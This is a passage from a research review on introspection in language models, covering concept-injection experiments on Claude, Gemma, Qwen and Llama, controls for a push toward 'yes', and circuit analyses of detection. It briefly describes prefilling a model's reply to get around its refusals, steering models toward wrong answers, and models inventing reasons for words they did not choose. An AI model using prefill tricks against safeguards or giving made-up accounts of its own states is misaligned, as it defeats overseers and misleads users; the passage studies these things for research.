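|---|---|---|
| None | Standard prompt | Reported a thought in 0 of 100 trials |
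| Concept vector | Standard prompt | Detected and named it in about 20% of trials |
| Concept vector | Standard prompt, with an invitation to discuss any concept if the answer is no | Detected it in 18% of 50 trials |
| Random vector, as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | Standard prompt | Detected it in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept vector | "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | Answered yes in 42% of 50 trials, against 20% without an injection |

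The absence of false positives is impressive because the model is prompted to expect an injection half the time. With 100 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far too low to explain the successes, which also required the right concept. The 20% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points if it comes from 50 trials, and choosing the best of many layers and strengths tends to inflate it. But trials in which the model noticed the injection and misnamed the concept counted as failures, so the rate of detection alone may be higher.

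Lindsey stresses that most trials failed. At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought even though the concept was affecting what it wrote. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it followed its denial with "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept overwhelmed the answer. An injection of "vegetables" led the model to write "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Some concepts went undetected even at strengths that worked for others. Detection worked best for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

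The successful answers also contain claims that nobody can check. Opus 4.1's answer to an injection of "algorithms" included a comparison to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. Lindsey counts only the detection and identification of the concept as grounded in the model's state, and says the rest may be made up.

The detector described earlier, which responds only to the length of an activation, should detect a random vector as easily as a concept vector of the same length. But Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected fewer of them than it did concept vectors at strength 2. This is evidence against a detector that measures length at the point of injection. The model could still have one that measures the disturbance in later layers, because those layers may respond less to a random direction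 than to a meaningful one.

Lindsey also reversed the concept vectors, which gives directions with no obvious meaning. At strength 4, Opus 4.1 detected the reversed vectors about as well as the originals. The concepts it named for reversed and random vectors had no discernible pattern and included "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these names, though it may really have detected the injections.

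Success also depended on how Anthropic had trained the models. Models that had only been pretrained did no better on injection trials than their false positive rates would predict. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these often reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected. But some older models did better in their helpful-only versions than in their released ones, which suggests that training can hide a model's ability to detect injected thoughts by making it reluctant to discuss them.

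### Checking for a general push toward "yes"

An injection might make a model say "yes" to anything, either by biasing it toward agreement or by making it less sure of its answers. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions to which the correct answer was no. Ten were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and ten were about the model, such as whether it gets tired or has a special interest in fruits. The injections did not increase the rate of "yes" answers. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2.

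This control supports the premise that concept vectors do not themselves push Claude toward "yes". The result may not hold for other models, since *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into small open models also make them more likely to say "yes" to factual questions. Even for Claude, the control is more convincing for questions the model can answer confidently than for vaguer ones. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections doubled the rate of "yes" answers. He found signs of introspective awareness in just 2 of 50 answers, so the explanation in the standard prompt evidently helps. In one of the two, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing".

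A concept vector might also produce a "yes" indirectly. If the vector made the model tend to talk about dust, the model could claim to detect a thought because that lets it bring up dust. Lindsey tested this by adding a line to the prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could deny the injection and still discuss dust. If the tendency had been producing the "yes" answers, many of them should have disappeared, but the detection rate hardly changed. However, answering "yes" remained an equally good way to reach the topic, so the tendency could still have contributed to some of the answers.

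Lindsey also simply asked the models, "What are you thinking about?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models. He regards this as less impressive, because a model can answer that question correctly just from an impulse to mention the concept.

### Telling an injected concept from text

The concept vectors come from activations the model produces while reading a request about the concept. Injecting the vector for "bread" might therefore make the model process its input as if the word were written there, in which case it would be misreading the text instead of reporting a thought.

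Lindsey gave each model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept over its tokens. In one version of the test, he asked the model to repeat the line, and only an exact repetition counted. In the other, he asked what word it thought about when it read the line. A judge compared the model's word with a list of ten, only one of which was the injected concept, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

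All the models got both answers right well above chance, and the two Opus models did best. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. It did this best with injections at the same layer as in the detection experiment.

Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since researchers already knew that the middle and late layers contain representations more abstract than the words on the page. He does find it notable that the request determines which information the model retrieves. Performance dropped substantially in the Opus models when he removed the words "Answer immediately". The test provides little evidence about metacognitive representation, because here too an impulse to say "bread" would be enough to produce the right answer.

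### Accepting a word the model did not choose

Developers and users can write part of a model's reply for it, which is known as prefilling. People sometimes use prefilling to get around a model's refusals, for example by making the model appear to have already agreed to a request. A model that can tell its own words from someone else's is harder to manipulate this way.

Lindsey again asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but this time he filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. He then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident. A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out that it would not have said "bread", or by checking the word against what it had been about to say when it first read the sentence.

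To find out which, Lindsey repeated the test with a vector for "bread" added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. It also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up reasons for their choice of stockings. A vector for a different word did not have this effect, so the model was not just reacting to a disturbance. The "bread" vector also had no such effect when he added it only at the question about whether the answer was an accident. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on its activations from before the answer.

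This is the most natural of Lindsey's tests, because nobody tells the model about injections or asks it to look for one. But comparing a word with an earlier prediction may not require the model to represent the prediction as its own intention. The test also seems to involve a different mechanism from the detection experiment. In Opus 4.1, injections worked best at a layer slightly past the middle, while injecting at the layer best for detection had no effect.

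In another test, models were told to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Lindsey says this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

### Newer models

Some newer Claude models are better at recognizing prefilled text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 14 models to estimate the probability that someone had tampered with one of their earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, compared with 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this scale, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. But the researchers changed only the text, so a model could have recognized that the writing was not in its usual style, and an outsider familiar with that style could have done the same.

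*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations with a technique that finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that tends to make the model say that token now or later. These directions reveal a small, changing set of unspoken words. According to Anthropic, Claude can report the words in this set when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report its other representations.

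Some of the unspoken words resemble reactions to the model's own behavior. "BUT" appears when the researchers prefill an answer that goes against the model's preferences, and "damn" appears when the model fails to suppress a thought they told it not to have. The second case is closer to what Lindsey's definition requires, since the model would have to register that the thought was there. But a single word is weak evidence of what the underlying state represents.

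Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so they use open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reuses Lindsey's prompt with such models, as do Lederman and Mahowald. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, even though its residual stream contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A low rate of reported detections, like Claude's 20%, may therefore underestimate how often a model detects injected concepts internally.

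Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) is more skeptical after rerunning the published injection experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. He accepts that only developers can test the models most likely to introspect, but says it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

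## Other explanations of injected-concept detection

Lindsey inferred from Claude's "yes" answers that it had recognized an unexpected thought. But injecting a concept changes many things in a model at once, and some of those changes could make it answer "yes" even if it recognized no such thought. Researchers have tested these other explanations mostly on open models, so their results may not apply to Claude.

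### A push toward "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This possibility matters most when the evidence is a small shift in probability. For example, Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, reported that an open model with 32 billion parameters seemed unable to detect injections until one looked at the probabilities behind its answers.

Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counts against a general push in Claude. But he counted how often the model said "yes", and the online post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that such counts can hide a bias. It looks instead at the log-odds of the two answers,

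$$\ell = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})},$$

and proposes that injections shrink $\ell$ toward zero, which makes the model less sure of any answer. Suppose an injection halves it. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model still says "no". If the question about injected thoughts starts at −3, the probability rises from about 5% to 18%. The log-odds of the factual question moved further, but only the other question produces noticeably more "yes" answers.

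The post tested 14 open models. On average, injections moved the log-odds of the detection question only 0.01 further toward "yes" than those of factual questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. In several models, injections also pushed questions like "Is the Earth round?" toward "no", which a bias toward "yes" would not explain. Results varied widely between models. The detection question moved 4.1 further toward "yes" than the factual ones in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.8 less in one with 32 billion. The comparison may also be too strict. If the log-odds of factual questions start further from zero, they have more room to shrink, and subtracting their shift could cancel out some real detection.

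If an injection only made a model less sure of its "no", it could raise the probability of "yes" to 50% but no higher. In one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Even if it was always right without an injection, it must have given "yes" an average probability of at least 77% after one. By the same arithmetic, it gave "no" an average probability of at least 77% without an injection. Becoming less sure therefore can't explain the change from "no" to "yes".

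Lederman and Mahowald found that injections rarely made two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, say "yes" to ordinary questions with the answer "no". False "yes" answers were more common when the questions copied the wording of the injection experiment. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent answers that it had hands it could feel, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model, about which it had no evidence, as into itself.

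At the layers where it rarely did this, Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than it affirmed any of the absurd claims. A general push toward answering "yes" therefore doesn't explain the large models' detections well. A push limited to questions of this kind could explain all the detections at some layers, and probably explains some at the others.

Researchers can avoid the problem of an injection pushing the model toward "yes" by not asking a yes-or-no question. In *Introspection via localization*, Victor Godet injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Even small models did better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. Godet, who had been skeptical, now suspects that models can detect injections but are reluctant to say so. Still, a model could pick the right sentence just because something about it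 seems odd.

### A sense that something is unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which uses a prompt instead of altering the activations directly. The prompt opens by telling the model at length that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must work it into every response.

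The models first had only two possible answers, an injected thought or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B rarely reported an injection on control trials and often reported one on injection trials, much as Claude had, but they also frequently reported one on gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection on control trials, but it did on 11% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials, so a paragraph about sushi was far more likely than an actual injection to make it report one.

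The researchers then told the models about all three kinds of trial and asked which one they were in. Qwen-3-32B mostly chose "control" regardless of the trial type, and Gemma also failed to distinguish the two interventions. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance with the main prompt and favored "injection". With a prompt formatted as a conversation, it answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | Llama answered "control" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
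|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama was right 45% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from guessing, but most of that success comes from recognizing control trials. The difference between injection and text trials was small even at the layer and strength where the model did best. When Llama reported some manipulation there, it attributed it to an injection in 52% of the cases where there had been one and in 38% of the cases where there had only been text.

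The gaslight trials are an imperfect comparison because the model can obey the text by reporting an injection. The text orders it to bring up sushi, and the instructions ask it to name the concept if it believes someone injected a thought. The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, where the activations still encode little beyond the words themselves, so an injection there may be hard to tell from a change in the text. Lindsey had the most success with Claude when injecting about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

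Failing the test also does not prove that a model has no access to its states. Someone may know she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or it came to her unprompted. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could represent a state without representing where it came from, and that passing their test would not prove a model had such a monitor. They claim only that the reports do not specifically track interventions on activations.

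That claim holds up for the models they tested. A signal that something is unusual is still the simplest explanation for most "yes" answers, but that signal can't respond equally to all disturbances. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random noise of the same size, the average rise in the probability of "yes" fell from 21.1 percentage points to 0.24.

### Inferring an anomaly and guessing the concept

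A model could also answer "yes" by inference. Injecting "bread" makes the model assign more probability to words about bread, so it may assign low probability to the researcher's ordinary sentences. It could infer from this mismatch that someone has interfered, much as a person might infer that she is tired from how often she has to reread a page.

Lederman and Mahowald tested this by showing Qwen a transcript of the injection experiment and asking whether the model in the transcript had received an injection, while injecting a concept into Qwen itself. If Qwen were judging by how improbable the text looked, it should have said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. With injections at early layers, it said "yes" much less often, and the first version of the paper presented this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state.

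They later lost confidence in that conclusion because the prompt about another model was also much longer, and equally long prompts about Qwen itself reduced its reports to a similar level. A short prompt about a second model called "Chat" raised the "yes" rate again, though it often stayed below the rate for questions about Qwen itself. The remaining gap supports direct access, but it depends on an unusual prompt format, so inference is still a possible explanation.

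Odd text alone never led either model to report a thought. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by changing the standard prompt, in which the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." They replaced this reply with the name of a concept, so that the model appeared to have answered "Bread." for no reason. When there was also an injection, the visible word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, the largest gains at any layer were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection.

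Tests with 821 injected concepts provide some evidence that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model registers that something happened but not what. Qwen detected 54% of the injections at its best layer, but it didn't name more than 14% of the concepts correctly at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of its wrong guesses. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Qwen may treat "apple" as a default, since it gives the word a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. But Llama gives it only 0.01%, and nobody has explained why Llama guesses "apple" too.

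Qwen's wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words into its answers, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. When the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often for injections at the later layers. Both results suggest that the vector often supplies the right word while the model is writing, after it has said "yes". When the injection continues during the answer, correct names therefore add little evidence for a metacognitive representation.

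Lederman and Mahowald told their automated grader to accept any concept related to the injected one as correct, including "cold" for "snow", so it counted only unrelated guesses as wrong. This weakens their argument that if the model had some access to the concept, its wrong guesses would at least be related to it. The low rate of correct naming under such generous grading is better evidence for the hypothesis, as is how often the model guessed "apple".

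### Reports that bypass the state

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes a more general problem. Researchers change a state to see whether the report changes with it. If $I$ is the intervention, $s$ the state and $r$ the report, they want to find

$$I \rightarrow s \rightarrow r,$$

but the same result could come from

$$I \rightarrow r.$$

In the second case the report is accurate but does not depend on the state. A push toward "yes" is one example.

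Morris and Plunkett originally thought that Lindsey's detection question was the only test that avoided the problem, because a concept vector has nothing to do with the idea of an injection.

A reader objected that a model might say "yes" only to get a chance to mention the concept. The reader compared the model to a playwright who has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. She has the patient say "yes" when the surgeon asks whether he feels anything, so that he can then describe an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett then added a note that even the detection question might not avoid bypassing.

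Lindsey responded to this objection with a control that let the model discuss any concept after answering "no". Someone in the discussion proposed a stricter test in which the experimenter tells the model that the injections are about one concept, then injects another. If the injection only makes the model favor answers that lead to the injected concept, the model should now lean toward "no", because "yes" no longer leads to that concept.

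*Introspection or entropy?* includes a test much like this. It asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans, for example, while injecting "masquerades", and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. None of the 14 models shifted toward "yes" significantly more when the injected concept matched the one in the question. A model could not mention masquerades in a one-word answer to a question about oceans, so the aardvark explanation does not fit these models well. A general disturbance and a content-agnostic signal both fit them better.

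The post goes too far in concluding that the models have no metacognitive representation. Lindsey's definition allows a representation of a thought as merely out of place, and that would also respond equally to both concepts. But if the models had such a representation, their reports would be false, because nobody had injected a thought about oceans.

### Detecting an injection that has ended

In most of these experiments, the vector is still active while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed this weakness in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then switched the injection off and asked about it in a second message. A transformer stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for attention to use later. The text was the same with or without the injection,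 so these stored results were the only trace of it.

When *Introspection or entropy?* appeared, a member of the team pointed out in the comments that its vectors had stayed on throughout. Switching the vector off prevents it from directly raising the probability of the concept's name. It doesn't remove every disturbance, because the vector has already altered the stored results that the model uses to answer.

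In the controls, injecting a concept barely changed the model's answers to questions with an obvious "yes" or "no" answer. It shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the detection question was 39.1 points, but with some prompts the answers to these error-prone questions shifted more than the detection answers did. So the model's uncertainty may explain part of the shift on the detection question.

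The researchers tried 24 prompts, each pairing one of four descriptions of the intervention with one of five background documents or none. The increase from 0.3% to 39.9% came from a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and quoted Lindsey's abstract. Documents about gardening and the history of introspection in psychology helped much less, so a cheerful tone or a related topic cannot explain the improvement.

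But an accurate explanation wasn't necessary. When the researchers told the model vaguely that some concept would be more salient and asked whether one seemed so, its average accuracy over trials with and without an injection was 68% without a document and 84% with a passage of meaningless Latin. The researchers acknowledge that a model could answer this question from the concept itself, without noticing any intervention. They also falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights toward a concept. With the document about introspection, it reported this nonexistent finetuning with 84% accuracy, compared with 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. Like Singh and colleagues' models, it seemed to detect that something had happened without identifying what.

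The same prompts can have the opposite effect on another model. The document about introspection cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model then reported an injection on 97% of the trials without one. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect injections, and a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

The experiment also challenges the idea that models register nothing about an injected concept's content. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. They read the answer from layer 62, just before the last layers suppress it. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and with the best prompt they recovered 1.66. The model identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". Merely making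 the model more likely to say the word "programming" would not produce the right digit from a shuffled list.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. A stored representation of programming could make the word "programming" stand out in the list, much as a conversation about programming would. The model also identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance, so it may use one signal to detect an injection and another to identify the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention and its concept, and say that none of their results requires a second-order process.

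### What trained detection can show

Low detection rates might mean that the information isn't available inside the model, or only that the model doesn't use it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven open models to report injections. The training examples covered 500 concepts and included trials with no injection and trials with random noise, where the correct answer was "no". On 121 new concepts, finetuning raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%. The finetuned model named 71.2% of the concepts and never reported an injection when there was none. Results varied across models, and Llama 3 8B's detection rate reached only 43.3%.

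The information is therefore available in at least some of these models, and they can learn to report it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa call this a form of privileged access.

The trained models do not detect anomalies in general, however. The researchers made new vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% of those made by one standard method, whose directions were quite different. A detector of this kind can be very simple. Suppose $h'$ is the activation, $\mu$ its expected value for that prompt, and $\Sigma$ a matrix describing how activations normally vary. Under simple assumptions, the best test for a vector $v$ is whether

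$$v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h' - \mu)$$

exceeds a threshold. This measures how far the activation has moved along $v$, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. It is a more selective relative of the detector that measures an activation's length, and nothing in it represents the activation as a state of the model.

Training can show that a report is possible, but not that an untrained model makes its reports in the same way. Singh and colleagues exclude finetuned models from their experiments because training may install a mechanism that serves only the test. They expect that a model could also be trained to pass their three-way test.

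The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though weakening the added weights by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. The ability to detect steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered Gemma toward wrong answers to factual questions, it gave those answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training. Part of the increase occurs because strong steering makes untrained models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stay fluent. But if the models had learned to represent the injection as interference with their own thinking, they made no evident use of that representation except to report the injection.

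## The circuit behind detection

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone how it detects an injected thought, so they have also looked for the mechanism. Lindsey suggested that Claude might have an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. He also wondered why training would create one, since concept injection never occurs during training. He and several coauthors then searched for such a mechanism in the 62-layer model Gemma-3-27B and reported the results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

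They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and ran 100 trials for each. Gemma reported an injected thought in 38% of these trials and in none of the control trials, but the detection rate varied widely by concept. It always detected "garlic" and never detected "silk", "mirrors" or "irony". Gemma did best with concrete, vivid things, whereas Claude had done best with abstract nouns. The absence of false positives depends on the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, but some other numbers, such as "Trial 30", reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

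### Features that produce "no"

Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP with its average from runs without injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No other component had as large an effect, and replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

To look inside these networks, they used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that split a network's output into many features. Feature $f$ has an activation $a_f$, usually zero, and adds a fixed direction $d_f$ to the residual stream in proportion to it. Its direct push toward "yes" over "no" is

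$$a_f\, d_f \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}),$$

where $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two words. The researchers selected the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "no" and called them gates.

Many gates are most active when there is no injection. Their activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger, and it also falls if the vector is reversed. Gemma therefore seems to answer "no" by default, and an injection weakens that default.

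A single feature cannot produce this pattern, so the researchers looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that reduce the gates' activity. They found hundreds of thousands, concentrated just after the injection, and called them evidence carriers. Each responds to disturbances in a particular direction, so together they cover many directions.

The researchers tested both groups by changing a feature's activation to a target value $a_f^*$, which means adding

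$$(a_f^* - a_f)\, d_f$$

to the layer's output. In injected runs, they returned features to their values from control runs. They call this ablation, but it turns the gates back on instead of deleting them. In uninjected runs, they did the opposite and copied in the features' values from injected runs.

| Features changed | Detection in injected runs, after restoring control values | Detection in uninjected runs, after copying injected values |
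|---|---|---|
| Top gates (up to 200) | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers (about 441,000) | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| The 200 features that push hardest toward "yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |

The gates are therefore necessary, and partly sufficient, for most detections. The result for the "yes" features suggests that an injection leads to detection mainly by weakening the "no" answer.

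### Following "bread" through the layers

Gemma detected "bread" in 91% of trials. To trace how, the researchers measured how strongly the injection changed each feature and how strongly that feature changed the answer. If $s$ is the injection strength and $\Delta L$ the total change in the answer's score $L$, a feature's importance is

$$I_f = \frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_f}\,\frac{\partial a_f}{\partial s'}\,ds'.$$

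A feature that responds strongly to bread but has no effect on the answer gets a score of zero.

At layer 37, the vector activates some features related to food, including one for meal descriptions, and others unrelated to food. These feed into evidence carriers in the following layers. One of the strongest carriers for bread, at layer 41, normally responds to interjections and informal phrases. It is also among the strongest for "trees" and "constellations". (The researchers ranked it by its effect on a different gate in the same layer as the main one.) The paths then converge on the main gate at layer 45. As that gate's activity falls, it promotes "no" less, and Gemma can report a thought.

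Restoring all the carriers to their control values roughly doubled the main gate's activation, which confirms that they normally suppress it. The same happened even for "monuments", which Gemma never detected, although the injection had suppressed the gate less. Gemma may miss such concepts because the suppression is too weak. But across concepts, the gate's activation correlated only weakly with detection (−.23), so this gate explains little of the difference in detection between garlic and silk.

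Naming the concept depends mostly on different, later parts of the model. When the researchers began Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Restoring the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. Restoring the carriers lowered it to 38.3%, so the carriers seem to hold some information about which concept is present. Gemma also detected injections most often in the middle layers, while it kept getting better at naming them as they moved toward the last layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect injections they cannot name.

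### Where the ability comes from

Before any finetuning, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. To find which stage of training changes this, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published versions from each stage. It still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart after supervised finetuning on example dialogues. It first succeeded after direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

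The researchers then trained OLMo themselves on 5,000 such pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

| Training | Difference |
|---|---|
| OLMo after supervised finetuning, no further training | −11.5 points |
| More supervised finetuning, on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
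| Preference training on the base model, without supervised finetuning | +8.4 |

The comparison between better and worse answers therefore matters more than the answers themselves. The subject of the answers matters little, since even pairs about mathematics produced some ability, though the researchers do not know why.

Part of the explanation may be that preference training teaches the model to answer "no" by default. Gemma's detection rate on injected trials is about the same before and after its later training, but its false positive rate falls from 42% to zero. If an injection disrupts this default, the model could detect injections without ever having needed a detector for them, which would partly answer Lindsey's question. Training also seems to change the circuit, because the main gate responds much less to injections in the base model.

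Base models can still locate injections. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the base version of OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time with injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A simple classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. The claim that base models cannot detect injections therefore applies to yes-or-no reports, which Rubin and colleagues did not test.

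Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The gates responded to injections as before, so they are not just part of the refusal mechanism.

The researchers got a larger improvement by training a single vector and adding it at layer 29 in every run. On 100 concepts that were not in its training data, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false positives. Gemma both detected and named the concept 54.7 points more often. The researchers conclude that the vector mostly amplifies an existing detection mechanism, since one fixed vector could hardly contain a new one. But the main gate also became less important, and more of the effect passed through the last few layers, so accurate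 detection does not always depend heavily on that gate.

### A similar circuit in smaller models

Zou and colleagues found a similar division of labor in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They injected a concept at one of ten words, or at none, asked the model for that word's label, or "none", and scored only the first token of the answer. The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection on average, but these trials used only concepts that the researchers had selected because models located them well.

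Attention heads are the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change. Restoring these heads to their uninjected values raised Gemma's "none" answers in injected trials from 23.8% to 80.7%. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position the model reported. When the gate heads' values came from an injection at one word and the router heads' values from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in at most 5%.

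The earlier study found no important individual heads, but it tested heads one at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues looked for groups of heads. Their task also requires attention to carry information from the altered word to the end of the prompt. But the circuits may not extend to all small models. In those tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a general shift toward affirmative answers explained the whole rise in "yes" responses.

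### A monitor or an alarm

The model would meet Lindsey's criterion if it represented a thought as out of place, and the Gemma circuit contains a plausible candidate for that representation. Injecting "granite" and injecting "constellations" activate partly different carriers, but these carriers turn down the same gates. The gates therefore respond to something that very different injections have in common. Since the text never changes, that common feature must be in the model's own processing.

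Gemma also doesn't seem to rely on the simplest detection mechanisms. The length of a concept's vector barely predicts detection (correlation −.15), which is evidence against a simple length detector. A single direction that favors "yes" can't explain the results either, because reversing it should favor "no". When the researchers injected the difference between two concepts that Gemma detects well, and then the reverse of that difference, Gemma detected both for 23.3% of such pairs.

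Another result suggests that the model computes something like surprise in the layers between the injection and the gates. The researchers took the average difference between well-detected and poorly detected concepts and added it to Gemma's activations while it answered ordinary prompts. The difference from layer 37 made its answers more assertive but no more surprised, while the difference from layer 45 made them both more assertive and more surprised. This is the best evidence that the circuit registers an anomaly, although a model can sound surprised without representing one of its own thoughts as surprising.

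The main argument for a first-order alarm is how the gates behave in ordinary text. The main gate is most active around emphatic refusals and negative answers, as in "can't say no", and another responds to phrases like "look no further". These features seem to be about the next word, so an injection that turns them down may only stop Gemma from saying "no", and a stock reply about an injected thought can then appear instead. The "Trial 30" result shows that a harmless change in the text can also trigger that reply. The evidence carriers also have ordinary roles, such as responding to geological terms or interjections. But the descriptions of these features are based on the passages that activate them most, so they could miss a second role that appears only when someone asks the model about its thoughts.

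Zou and colleagues argue that their models do not translate the injection directly into a report, because the gate heads can suppress the report even when the router heads supply the position. They call this indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but it is weak, since a smoke alarm with an off switch would behave the same way. They also found that random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more reports than no injection. This rules out an alarm that responds to any large change, but it is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that the models represent their activations as altered, since a random vector alters them too. Either an alarm or a metacognitive representation could explain the result if random vectors have little effect on later layers.

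Singh and colleagues describe the Gemma study as a first step toward the mechanistic evidence they want. They would be more convinced if the model also used the signal as information about its own processing, for example to become more cautious. So far, the gates have only been shown to play a role in the model's answer about injected thoughts. The trained vector offers a rough test of whether better detection brings better self-knowledge, and the results were poor. With the vector, Gemma recognized answers that someone else had written for it 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%, and it admitted less often that a hint had changed its answer. The scores may have fallen because the researchers trained the vector on short, confident replies, which made Gemma's answers to these tests much shorter.

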